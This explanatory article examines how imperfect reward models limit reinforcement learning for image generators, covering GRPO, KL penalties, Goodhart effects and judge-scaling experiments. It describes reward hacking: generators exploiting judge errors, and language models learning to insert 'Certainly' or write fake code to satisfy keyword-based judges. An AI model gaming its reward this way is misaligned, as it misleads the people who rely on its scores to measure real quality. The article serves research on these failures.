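# Does the Reward Model Limit What Reinforcement Learning Can Add to an Image Generator?

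## How an image generator is trained against a judge

A text-to-image generator draws a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images, a stage called pretraining. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) describes reinforcement learning (RL) as a common last step. In RL, the generator draws images, an automatic judge scores each one, and the training program adjusts the generator to make high-scoring images more likely.

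The judge, also known as the reward model, makes mistakes, which raises the questions of whether the generator can improve beyond the judge's ability to tell good images from bad ones, and whether a better judge would produce a better generator. The judge does not need to be able to draw. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used an object detector, which cannot produce images, as the judge and raised a generator's score on a test of object counts, colours and positions from 0.63 to 0.95. If the judge does limit the generator, the limit comes from which differences between images the judge can detect.

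### From noise to image

Most current image generators are diffusion models or flow models. Both start from random numbers, which on a screen would look like static, and turn them into a picture over a few dozen steps. To train a diffusion model, developers add noise to real images little by little, and a neural network learns to undo each addition. A flow model learns a more direct route. Take a real image x₀ and a sample of pure noise x₁, and mix them:

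x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁, with t between 0 and 1.

The network receives the mixture and learns to predict the direction x₁ − x₀, which leads from the image to the noise. To generate a new image, the program starts at t = 1 and follows the predicted direction backwards to t = 0. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the open generator used in many experiments on this subject, takes 40 such steps by default.

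In pretraining, the network has a known target because the developers know which noise they added. Reinforcement learning on images has no single right answer, since countless different pictures fit a prompt such as "a red bus in the rain". He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, contrast this with mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. But training needs only a number for each finished image, and any rule that produces one will do. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded smaller file sizes, and the generator learned to leave out backgrounds and smooth over what remained.

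### One training step

Black and colleagues called their method DDPO. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) independently arrived at much the same idea in *DPOK*, published the same month. Both groups treated drawing an image as a chain of decisions. At each step the generator turns a noisy image into a slightly less noisy one, and the only reward comes at the end, when the judge scores the result. It isn't feasible to compute the probability that a diffusion model draws a particular finished image, but each step is a draw from a bell curve, whose probability is easy to compute. The training program can therefore raise the probability of every step that led to a well-scored image.

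Most recent work uses a variant called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which came from the training of language models. Liu and colleagues adapted it to flow models in May 2025 under the name Flow-GRPO, and by March 2026 Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, counted more than 200 papers in this line of work. For one prompt, the generator draws a group of images, each from its own random noise. The judge scores them all. The program then computes an "advantage" for each image i from its score R_i:

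A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

The training algorithm adjusts the network to make the steps that produced images with a positive advantage more probable and the steps that produced the others less probable. A clipping rule limits how far one update can shift these probabilities. The updated generator then generates new images, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the judge gives four images the scores 10, 4, 4 and 2. The mean is 5, so the differences from it are 5, −1, −1 and −3. Their squares average 9, so the standard deviation is 3. Dividing each difference by 3 gives advantages of about 1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1. The first image becomes more likely and the last less likely. The middle two also become slightly less likely because they scored below the mean.

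Only an image's score relative to the others in its group counts. Scores of 5.10, 5.04, 5.04 and 5.02 give the same four advantages. A judge that is too generous to every image does no harm, but a judge whose tiny score differences are noise changes the generator as much as one whose differences are meaningful. He et al. mention Pref-GRPO, a method that compares images in pairs to avoid such "illusory advantages".

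If all four scores are 4, every difference is zero and so is every advantage (programmers usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero). The generator learns nothing from this group, whether the four images are all superb or all hopeless. In a real case from Black and colleagues, the generator never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike" before training, and they judged that it would probably never have improved if trained on this prompt alone. It did improve, because what it learned from easier prompts carried over.

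Flow models needed one more change because, once the starting noise is fixed, an ordinary flow model follows a single path to a single image. Its steps involve no chance, so the program has no probabilities to raise or lower. Liu and colleagues add a little fresh noise at every step, with a correction that keeps the overall distribution of images the same. If they add too little, the generator explores few alternatives and learns slowly, while too much ruins the images and drops the reward to zero. They also found that using only 10 rough steps per image during training is enough and makes training more than four times faster. The finished generator still uses its usual 40.

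### What the judges can and cannot detect

Many judges are neural networks trained on human choices. Xu, Liu and colleagues (*ImageReward*, 2023) had annotators rank several images for each of 8,878 prompts, which gave about 137,000 pairs. They then trained the ImageReward network to give the preferred image in each pair the higher score. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (*Pick-a-Pic*, 2023) trained PickScore on choices from a web app where people generated images and said which they liked better. PickScore and HPSv2, a third judge from the same period, adapt CLIP, a network that places images and texts in a common space so that a picture lies close to a fitting caption. ImageReward uses a related network, BLIP.

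Such a scorer combines looks, realism and fit to the prompt into one number, so an attractive picture of three cats can outscore a plain picture of the four cats the user asked for. The LAION aesthetic predictor, as *ReNO* (2024) notes, does not even receive the prompt, so it cannot penalise an attractive picture of the wrong thing.

Newer judges build on a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text and produces text. UnifiedReward is one example. Another is HPSv3, for which Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, started from a VLM with 7 billion parameters and trained it on about 1.5 million pairs. They also measured how often various judges choose the image that people preferred, where guessing would give 50%:

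| Judge | ImageReward test set | Pick-a-Pic test set | HPDv2 test set | HPDv3 test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

HPSv3 is the most accurate of these four judges on every dataset in the table, with its widest lead on HPDv3, which comes from the same collection as its training data. Its accuracy ranges from 67% to 85% depending on whose choices it has to predict, partly because people disagree. Xu and colleagues found that two annotators preferred the same image only 65% of the time, so a judge that scores 65% on their data may be about as good as a single annotator.

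A VLM can also answer direct questions about an image, and its probability of answering "yes" to "does this show the prompt?" can serve as a score. It is more flexible than a CLIP-based scorer, but Bhatnagar notes that VLM-based measures lean towards "yes". Bhatnagar also found that the study's two automatic judges, a VLM and an object detector, counted reliably up to five objects but not six or seven.

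Rule-based judges check one aspect of an image and ignore the rest. The best known is *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), which uses an object detector to look for the things named in the prompt. The program counts them and compares the centres of their boxes to determine whether one is left of or above another. It then greys out the background, and a CLIP model identifies each object's colour. It has no rules for anatomy, lighting or beauty. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators 83% of the time, while annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time. It has trouble with clip art and overlapping objects of the same type, and it can recognise only 80 kinds of object.

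Liu and colleagues designed the reward to give partial credit. If the prompt asks for four giraffes and the detector finds five, the score is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Their second judge uses a text reader to compare the lettering in the image with the requested words, and deducts for every character that would have to change. A sign that reads "BAKERV" instead of "BAKERY" scores 5/6, however bad the rest of the picture looks.

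### Choosing without training, and limits on training

A good scorer can also improve results without any change to the generator. In best-of-N, the generator draws N images for one prompt, and only the one the scorer rates highest is kept. Xu and colleagues used ImageReward to choose among 64 images this way. Best-of-N takes about N times as much compute per picture, whereas RL fine-tuning takes a lot of compute once and then adds none. Best-of-N is a useful baseline for RL because it shows how much selection alone can improve the results.

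During RL, the generator drifts and may start to draw images unlike any the judge learned from. Learned judges are accurate only within the range of their training data, as He and colleagues point out. In reward hacking, the generator raises its score by exploiting the judge's errors, without making better images. Formally, they define a reward as hackable if some generator that maximises it has lower true quality than the original generator.

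The usual precaution is a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the trained generator's distribution of images has moved from the original one. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they part. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the price of moving away. For a flow model, the program can compute the penalty at each step from the squared difference between the directions that the trained and the original network predict. The penalty has a cost, as He and colleagues stress. It slows learning and ties the generator to an original that was not very good to begin with, so it may block real improvements along with false ones.

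### Hard cap, slope and peak

"The judge limits the generator" could mean several things, and they call for different remedies.

The limit could be a hard cap, a level that training cannot pass. An optician who chooses lenses by asking a patient to read a chart can improve them until the patient reads the bottom row. After that, the chart can't show which lenses are better. Similarly, when the judge gives four images equal scores, GRPO has no basis for preferring one to another. If this is how judges limit generators, only a judge that can detect finer differences will help.

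A slope is a milder limit, in which the generator gains less for the same amount of change. If the judge's scores are right somewhat more often than wrong, the generator still improves, but many of its changes are wasted. More training can partly make up for a poor judge in this case.

When the limit is a peak, image quality rises for a while and then falls, even though the judge's score keeps climbing. Similarly, a pupil graded on length will at first write better essays, because they contain more, but will later pad them. In this case, stopping training in time matters as much as the choice of judge. These limits can occur together. For example, quality may rise only slowly as the score climbs, and also peak early.

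A training run's reward curve is not enough to distinguish these cases, because the reward is the judge's own score, errors included. Liu and colleagues, for example, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against the GenEval detector twice, with and without the KL penalty, and both runs reached 0.95. But on a separate set of prompts, an image-quality score that was 4.07 before training fell to 4.01 with the penalty and 2.77 without it. The ImageReward score rose from 0.87 to 1.03 with the penalty and fell to 0.44 without it.

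Training therefore needs an outside check, a person or program that rates the images but did not supply the reward. The check also has to differ in kind from the judge. When Liu and colleagues used PickScore as the reward and left out the penalty, none of their outside quality scores fell below its starting value, probably because those scores overlap with what PickScore measures. Yet the generator had settled on a single style and drew nearly the same picture from every starting noise. Bhatnagar had a related problem when comparing an RL-trained generator with best-of-N. A detector similar to the one used in training gave the RL-trained generator a larger lead than people did, while a VLM similar to the best-of-N picker showed no lead.

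## What the mathematics says about learning from an imperfect judge

The hard cap, the slope and the peak each follow from a short calculation about an idealised generator that can raise or lower the probability of each image separately. Real generators can't do this because one network produces all their images, and the difference matters a good deal. But the ideal case has an exact solution, so we start there and relax the assumptions afterwards.

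### Images with equal scores keep their proportions

Take a single prompt. Let p₀(x) be the probability that the original generator draws image x, and r(x) the judge's score for it. Training with a KL penalty maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, and He and colleagues state the known solution:

p*(x) = p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. For any generator p, the training objective equals β ln Z − β × KL(p, p*), as one can check by writing out the KL divergence. Z does not depend on p, and the divergence is zero when p equals p* and positive otherwise, so no generator does better than p*.

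Training therefore multiplies each image's old probability by a factor that depends only on its score. If β is 1, one extra point makes an image about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. If β is 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. For two images a and b, the relative probability becomes

p*(a)/p*(b) = p₀(a)/p₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

When a and b have the same score, the last factor is 1 and the ratio stays what it was before training. The proportions among images that the judge scores equally therefore never change, however small β is.

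The judge's errors put a hard cap on the share of correct images that training can reach. Suppose that 40% of the original generator's images for a prompt are correct, and that a pass/fail judge passes 95% of the correct images and 35% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 images, 380 correct ones and 210 wrong ones pass. At most, training can stop the generator from drawing images like the 410 that fail, so that 380 out of every 590 images, or 64%, are correct. If the judge passes only 10% of the wrong images, 60 of them pass instead of 210, and the limit rises to 380 out of 440, or 86%.

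A generator can reach these limits while staying close to its starting distribution. Putting all the probability on passing images requires a KL divergence of ln(1/0.59), about 0.5, with the lenient judge and about 0.8 with the stricter one. Every image then gets the same score, so the scores provide no further training signal.

The ratio between the two pass rates sets the cap. The odds of a correct image start at 40 to 60, and training can at best multiply them by 95/35 or 95/10, depending on the judge. Wrongly accepting an image lowers the cap more than wrongly rejecting one. For example, a very strict judge that passes only half of the correct images but just 5% of the wrong ones multiplies the odds by 10, for a limit of 87%, slightly better than the 86% above.

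He and colleagues point out that if two images score equally but the original generator rarely produced one of them, the trained generator will rarely produce it either. They propose periodically replacing the original generator in the penalty with a recent copy of the trained one. If each round runs to its optimum, k rounds have the same effect as dividing β by k. This weakens the penalty, but images with equal scores still keep their proportions. Dropping the penalty doesn't change those proportions either. In *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived the best small update to a generator, which changes each image's probability in proportion to its current probability times its advantage. Images with equal scores have equal advantages, so their probabilities grow or shrink by the same percentage.

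### A weaker judge makes the same change worth less

Many judges give graded scores that are right more often than wrong. Let q(x) be the true quality of an image. Among the images that the original generator draws for the prompt, let σ_q be the spread (standard deviation) of quality, σ_r the spread of the scores, and ρ the correlation between score and quality. If training changes the generator only a little, 1/β is small and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. Then:

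- Each image's probability changes by the fraction (r(x) − average score)/β.
- Average quality rises by the covariance of score and quality divided by β, which is ρ × σ_r × σ_q / β.
- The KL divergence is about σ_r²/(2β²), so σ_r/β equals √(2 KL).

Putting the last two lines together gives the slope:

gain in quality ≈ ρ × σ_q × √(2 KL).

The approximation is exact for any amount of change if scores and qualities jointly follow a bell curve (a bivariate normal distribution), so it is reasonable to try it at a KL divergence of 2, where the square root is 2. Training with a judge of ρ = 0.5 then raises average quality by one σ_q, which puts the trained generator's average image above 84% of the original ones. With ρ = 0.8, the gain is 1.6 σ_q, and the average image is better than about 95% of the originals.

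In this model, training with the weaker judge can still reach any level of quality. It can also produce a gain of 1.6 σ_q, but at a KL divergence of 5.1 instead of 2, because the divergence needed for a given gain grows with the square of the ratio between the correlations. In practice, the larger divergence is a risk because a judge is less reliable on images unlike those it learned from.

Developers' published accuracy figures translate into ρ under the same bell-curve assumption. A judge ranks a random pair correctly with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 67% for ρ = 0.5 and 80% for ρ = 0.8. HPSv3's results on the four datasets in the earlier table, from 67% to 85%, cover about the same range. But these results shouldn't be converted into ρ for training, which is the correlation among images that one generator draws for one prompt. Those images may be harder to tell apart than the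 pairs in a test set. A judge can also do well across prompts by detecting which prompts are easy, but that doesn't help GRPO, which compares images only within a group.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that no judge can beat the slope for ρ = 1. In their model, the qualities of possible outputs are independent draws from a bell curve with spread σ. The gain is then at most σ√(2K), where K is the allowed KL divergence. They also proved a limit that comes from the judge's training data. If the judge learned from M comparisons, the gain is at most

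σ × √(2 ln(1 + 2pM)),

where p is the share of all possible outputs that suit a given prompt. It stands for how far comparisons made for one prompt help with another.

This ceiling rises very slowly as the number of comparisons grows. If every comparison helped with every prompt (p = 1), going from ImageReward's 137,000 pairs to HPSv3's 1.5 million would raise the ceiling by 9%, from 5.0σ to 5.5σ. With p = 1/1,000, it would rise by 19%, from about 3.4σ to 4.0σ. These are limits on what the data can support, and a larger network or better labels can still bring a judge closer to them.

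### Why quality can peak

The slope calculation applies at every stage of training, with the current generator in place of the original. Quality rises as long as score and quality are positively correlated among the images the current generator produces. It peaks when that correlation reaches zero, and after that, raising the score lowers quality.

Whether this happens depends on the kind of error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) considers a judge whose score is the true quality plus independent noise. Training on this score selects partly for the noise. If quality and noise both follow bell curves, the share of the score's gain that comes from true quality is Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(noise)), or one half if the two vary equally. This share stays the same throughout training, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls.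 This effect is called regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

A peak occurs only if the generator leaves the range in which the judge was reliable, which they call extremal Goodhart. In their example, which resembles the pupil graded on length, longer answers were better throughout the judge's training data, so the generator writes answers longer than any in that data.

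Gao and colleagues measured the combined effect on language models. Human ratings are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which served to train smaller judges with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a generator against each small judge and used the large model to measure true quality. With d = √KL, and with the starting quality set to zero, two curves fit the results:

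| Method | Fitted true quality | Distance d at the peak | Height of the peak | Distance at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | d × (a − b × d) | a/(2b) | a²/(4b) | a/b |
| RL | d × (a − b × ln d) | exp(a/b − 1) | b × exp(a/b − 1) | exp(a/b) |

Setting the derivative to zero gives the maxima. The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods. The coefficient b bends the curve downwards, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to extremal Goodhart. They attribute the shortfall in a to regressional Goodhart.

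For RL, a was nearly the same for all judge sizes, while b fell steadily as the judge grew. Larger judges therefore had later and higher peaks. The peak is sensitive to b. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, it is at d = 2.7 and has a height of 1.36. If b drops to 0.4, the peak moves to d = 4.5, at almost three times the KL divergence, and rises to 1.79.

The generator's size mattered less. A generator with 6 billion parameters started with higher quality than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so it did not overfit to the judge's errors any sooner. A KL penalty did not improve the trade-off between quality and KL divergence in these runs. It had about the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

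Gao and colleagues also used the RL formula to estimate what happens if developers retrain the judge on fresh outputs during training. Using k judges in turn, each for an equal share of the distance, adds a term b × d × ln k to the formula. Taken literally, the formula then puts the peak k times as far out and makes it k times as high. They expect this result to break down once the stages become too short. Retraining still plausibly helps, because the new judge has been trained on images like those the generator now draws.

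Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. The RL formula is less reliable. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot hold near that point, and they chose it because the alternatives fitted worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL formula also fits methods that train on preference data without a separate judge, although a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

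Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter judge of true quality. As they varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the height of the peak grew roughly with √(ln M), as their theory predicts. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels, although for their smallest judge plain ln M fitted the noisy results slightly better. They chose or reweighted a generator's existing answers rather than training the generator. All of these fits come from text, so anyone who wants a and b for an image generator has to measure them.

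### The same limits for a picker

Best-of-N has the same accuracy limit as RL. Suppose it picks at random from the images that pass a pass/fail judge, or from all of them if none pass. With the lenient judge from the example, accuracy rises from 40% to 63% with four images and reaches the 64% limit with eight. With the stricter judge, it reaches 78% with four and 86% with eight. In this idealized calculation, RL's only advantage is that it avoids generating several images each time.

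A better picker always helps in the simplest cases. *T1* (2025) proves that, when a generator is right half the time and a picker is right more often than not, best-of-N is correct more often as the picker gets better at rejecting wrong outputs, for any N of at least 2. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a picker that ranks every pair correctly is optimal.

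With graded scores, a large N makes the result depend on how the picker behaves at the very top of its scale, because only the highest-scoring output is kept. A picker's ROC curve plots the share of correct outputs it passes against the share of wrong ones it passes as the pass mark varies. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on language models, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite a theoretical result that the reachable accuracy depends on the part of this curve where the pass mark is so high that almost no wrong outputs pass. Tests with a small N can't predict this accuracy, so two pickers that look equally good when choosing among four images may still have very different limits.

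The loss from imperfect selection also depends on the original generator. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows how the ROC curve and coverage, which is roughly how likely the generator is to produce good outputs, together determine this loss. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-N can do as well as any selection method with very good coverage and the right N. With an imperfect picker, however, its results get worse once N grows too large. An alternative method that discounts uncertain scores avoids this decline.

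An example from Gao and colleagues shows how this happens. A small judge with 12 million parameters scored answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 selected "A sponge". Best-of-100 selected an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher score from the judge but a lower true score than the sponge. A larger N makes the samples more likely to include an answer that the judge overrates.

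### An accurate judge can be a slow teacher

Razin and colleagues proved that training can be very slow even when the judge ranks outputs perfectly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas how strongly training changes the generator depends on how far apart they are. If the judge gives almost the same score to everything the generator is likely to produce, the training objective is nearly flat. Their lower bound on the time needed for a given gain scales with the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the bound ten times as long.

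They also studied an idealised generator in which every output has its own adjustable number. They proved that training it with a perfectly accurate judge can take arbitrarily long to improve true quality, while training it with a judge that ranks almost every pair wrongly can improve quality quickly, because that judge gives a very high score to one excellent output. They also proved that the better of two judges for one generator can be the worse one for another generator, since the spread of the scores depends on what each generator tends to draw.

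Razin and colleagues then tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, again using a reward model as the measure of true quality. One judge ranked every pair correctly, but they had squeezed its scores close together. Five learned judges ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the model's own answers correctly. Several of these still brought faster progress than the perfectly accurate judge, and early in training, using a learned judge raised true quality more than training on the true measure directly. With longer training, the gains from learned judges levelled off sooner and could reverse. After one pass through the data, the spread of a judge's scores predicted the true gain well (a correlation of 0.83), and spread and accuracy together predicted it better (0.94). These correlations rest on only six judges, one of which they had designed to be accurate but to produce slow progress.

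Models trained with more accurate judges did, however, typically reach a given true quality at a smaller KL divergence, as the slope formula predicts for a higher ρ. Training with a judge can therefore reach a given quality at a small KL divergence but still take a long time.

Squeezed scores slow down RLOO, the algorithm in the experiment above, because it does not divide by the spread of the scores. GRPO does, so squeezed scores don't slow it down, but dividing also amplifies the noise in scores that are nearly equal. Sun and colleagues found this to be a problem for image judges, which often give very similar scores to images of the same prompt. They stopped dividing by each group's spread and gave more weight to the largest advantages. With the same rewards, the 12-billion-parameter generator FLUX.1 Dev then reached 0.67 on GenEval, which was not among the rewards, compared with 0.54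 using the standard method. The much smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 reached 0.53, compared with 0.51. Part of what looks like a limit of the judge can therefore come from how the algorithm uses its scores.

### Random errors can average out

In the hard-cap example, the judge's errors are fixed for each image. A wrong image that passes once passes every time, so the ideal generator can learn to draw it. Suppose instead that the judge has the same error rates but errs at random, independently each time it scores an image. Every correct image then earns 0.95 on average and every wrong one 0.35, so with a small enough β the generator draws almost only correct images. Accuracy can approach 100% instead of being capped at 64%.

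Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, define the two kinds of error. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct. It is systematic if it depends on something else about the prompt or the output, such as a certain word. Let T be the share of correct outputs that the judge passes and F the share of wrong ones. With random errors, the average reward is

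F + (T − F) × (1 if the output is correct, 0 if it is wrong).

Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant F and leaves a signal of J = T − F, which is 0.60 for the lenient judge and 0.85 for the stricter one. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training in terms of J. If J is positive, the generator learns, and it learns faster when J is larger. If J is zero, it drifts, and if J is negative, it learns the wrong thing. Random errors therefore slow learning but don't limit how much the generator can eventually learn, as long as J stays positive.

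Experiments on language models mostly agree. Egashira and colleagues trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and reversed some of the verdicts at random. Moderate noise delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), raising both error rates from 5% to 30% lowered the best score on programming tests only from 0.892 to 0.869, though each setting was run only once. If random errors only shrink the signal, a higher learning rate should make up for them. Consistent with this, a correction proposed in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) recovered the lost performance, and according to Egashira and colleagues, it amounts to a change in the learning rate.

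The tolerance has limits that J does not explain. Gupta and Joshi cite a Qwen model that reached 72% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without noise. A Llama model in the same study collapsed with 30% reversed, where J is still 0.4. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that tolerance also varied by subject. Qwen tolerated 70% wrong reference answers in mathematics and science, but got worse with 50% wrong on problems about graphs. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) is more pessimistic and stresses that noise in practice is often systematic.

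### What changes when all images share one network

Most image judges are deterministic. They give the same image the same score every time, so their errors are tied to particular images. But a real generator can't adjust the probability of each image separately. Changing its weights affects many images at once, for this prompt and for others. An error that follows no pattern the network can learn is therefore random for practical purposes.

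Suppose, as a toy case, that the network can place objects carelessly, which gives the right number 40% of the time, or carefully, which gives it 90% of the time. The lenient judge's errors follow no recognisable pattern. Careless drawing then earns 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.4 = 0.59 on average, and careful drawing earns 0.89. Training therefore favours careful drawing, and the generator ends up 90% correct with a judge whose hard cap is 64%. The cap does not apply because the generator has learned a better way of drawing, whereas the ideal calculation only lets it choose among the images it already drew. Comparisons with best-of-N on images also suggest that a trained generator can do better than using the same reward to pick the best of N images.

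A shared network can also carry a skill over to prompts where the judge is of no use, as it did for the generator that learned to draw a dolphin on a bike from easier prompts. GenEval's detector knows only 80 kinds of object, but a generator could learn from cups and chairs how to place one thing to the left of another, then do the same with objects the detector can't recognise. Bhatnagar included 140 test prompts about such objects. An idealised generator that adjusts its output for each prompt separately would gain nothing on those prompts.

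Sharing does not help against systematic errors, and can make them worse. Suppose the detector passes 98% of images with overlapping giraffes, however many there are. Drawing overlapping giraffes then earns 0.98, more than the 0.89 for careful counting, and a network that learns this trick for giraffes may well apply it to zebras.

Egashira and colleagues deliberately built errors like this into their arithmetic task. One judge accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin its answers with the word, mostly went on to do the sum properly, and levelled off at 64% correct. Another judge accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to write code with an invented output, and the share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, against 86% with an error-free judge. Rewarding a word leads to a plateau if answers containing it tend to be better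 than average, and to collapse if they tend to be worse and are common from the start.

Systematic rejections of correct answers did less harm. When the judge rejected every English answer, one model switched to Chinese and then improved as usual, though with a delay.

The judge's initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. A judge that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer produced a plateau. When Egashira and colleagues halved that range by keeping only one side, the judge made fewer errors at first, but the results were worse, probably because the model learned to aim consistently too high or too low. Using an error-free judge at every tenth step was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse required one at every second step.

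The known faults of image judges are largely systematic. The detector struggles with overlapping objects, and VLMs tend to answer "yes" and count poorly above five. A generator can learn to draw more of the things that trigger these errors. The errors also change as the generator improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model judge that caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a strong one, so F rose from 32% to 83%. A cap calculated from the judge's error rates before training can therefore be too optimistic by the end.

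## Experiments that change the size of the judge

How much a better judge improves a real generator depends on what the generator's shared network learns, so finding out requires experiments as well as mathematics. A direct test is to train the same generator several times, each time with a judge of a different size, and have people rate the results. *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports this test at ByteDance, with judges of 1 to 26 billion parameters. Training with larger judges produced better generators, but later experiments only partly support this result.

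### RewardDance and the probability of "yes"

The RewardDance judges are VLMs from the InternVL family, which Wu and colleagues trained further on pairs of images. A judge receives the prompt, a reference image, a new image and an instruction with criteria, such as whether the objects and the lettering match the prompt. The instruction asks whether the new image is better than the reference. The reward is the probability that the judge answers "yes":

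r = P("yes" | reference image, new image, prompt, instruction).

This probability is a finer score than the answer. If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 for one image and 0.9 for another, it would answer "yes" for both, but training can still favour the second.

The reference images come from the generator, which generates up to 16 images for each prompt before training. The judge ranks these by comparing them in pairs. The trained generator scored 83.6 on the main test when the best two of 16 were the references, and 80.6 when the worst two were. This is probably because almost any image beats a poor reference, so the judge's scores bunch together near 1.

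The training method is ReFL rather than GRPO. ReFL calculates how small changes to the image would affect the judge's score, then adjusts the generator to raise that score. Training therefore depends on whether changes that raise the score also improve the image, as well as on whether the judge ranks finished images correctly. The usual accuracy figures measure only the ranking.

Wu and colleagues trained two generators this way, the open FLUX.1 Dev and ByteDance's own Seedream 3.0. Human raters scored the images for 240 prompts, on a scale up to 100, on whether they showed the main things each prompt described. The table below lists these ratings with the judges' accuracy on two sets of image pairs. The familiar pairs come from the same collection as the judges' training data but were not used in training, and the unfamiliar pairs come from public datasets, including ImageReward's.

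| Judge | Accuracy, familiar pairs | Accuracy, unfamiliar pairs | FLUX.1 Dev after RL | Seedream 3.0 after RL | Seedream 3.0 with search only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.0 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| 1B | 64.7% | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 | 75.1 |
| 2B | 69.4% | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 | 76.3 |
| 4B | 65.4% | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 | 78.4 |
| 8B | 74.9% | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 | 79.3 |
| 26B | 78.4% | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 | 80.5 |

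The last column shows results for search, which involves no training. A simpler version of the judge, which needs no reference image, discards the less promising images while the generator is still producing them. Larger judges helped here too. Search did slightly better than RL with the two smallest judges but worse with the other three.

Seedream improved with every increase in judge size, and FLUX with every increase but one. ByteDance's video generator, Seedance 1.0, also improved more with a larger judge. Raters compared its videos from before and after training. The share who preferred the trained version exceeded the share who preferred the original by 28 percentage points with the 1B judge and by 49 points with the 26B judge.

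Across the five judges, size predicted the generator's final quality better than either kind of accuracy did. The logarithm of the parameter count had a correlation of 0.98 with final quality for Seedream and 0.92 for FLUX. Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on unfamiliar pairs is a better predictor than accuracy on familiar pairs. That holds for Seedream, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.82, but not for FLUX, with 0.75 and 0.88. Five judges are too few to rank predictors with any confidence, but individual rows of the table also suggest that accuracy doesn't fully explain the gains. For example, accuracy on unfamiliar pairs did not change from 4B to 8B, yet Seedream gained 2.1 points.

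The gains also don't fit the slope formula well. If accuracy on unfamiliar pairs were a good proxy for the correlation ρ, replacing the 1B judge with the 26B one would have made the gain about 1.5 times as large at the same KL divergence. FLUX's gain became 1.8 times as large, and Seedream's became 13 times as large. Either the runs moved different distances from the original generator, or larger judges have some other advantage that pairwise accuracy doesn't capture.

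### Why FLUX gained so little from the largest judge

When the judge grew from 8B to 26B, its accuracy on unfamiliar pairs rose by 9 points, but FLUX gained only 0.6, which could easily be chance. If raters gave a single pass or fail for each of the 240 prompts, the standard error would be almost 3 points. Partial credit lowers it, but probably not enough to make a gain of 0.6 meaningful.

The judge probably did not limit FLUX to 73.6, since Seedream reached 84.8 with the same judge. Seedream started higher, and the hard cap depends on the starting point, so comparing odds is fairer. If we treat the ratings as shares of correct images, training multiplied Seedream's odds of a correct image by 1.95 and FLUX's by only 1.37. Unless the judge makes many more errors on FLUX's images, FLUX could have improved further with it. FLUX's network may lack the capacity to improve more, or the training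 may have been too short or poorly tuned for it.

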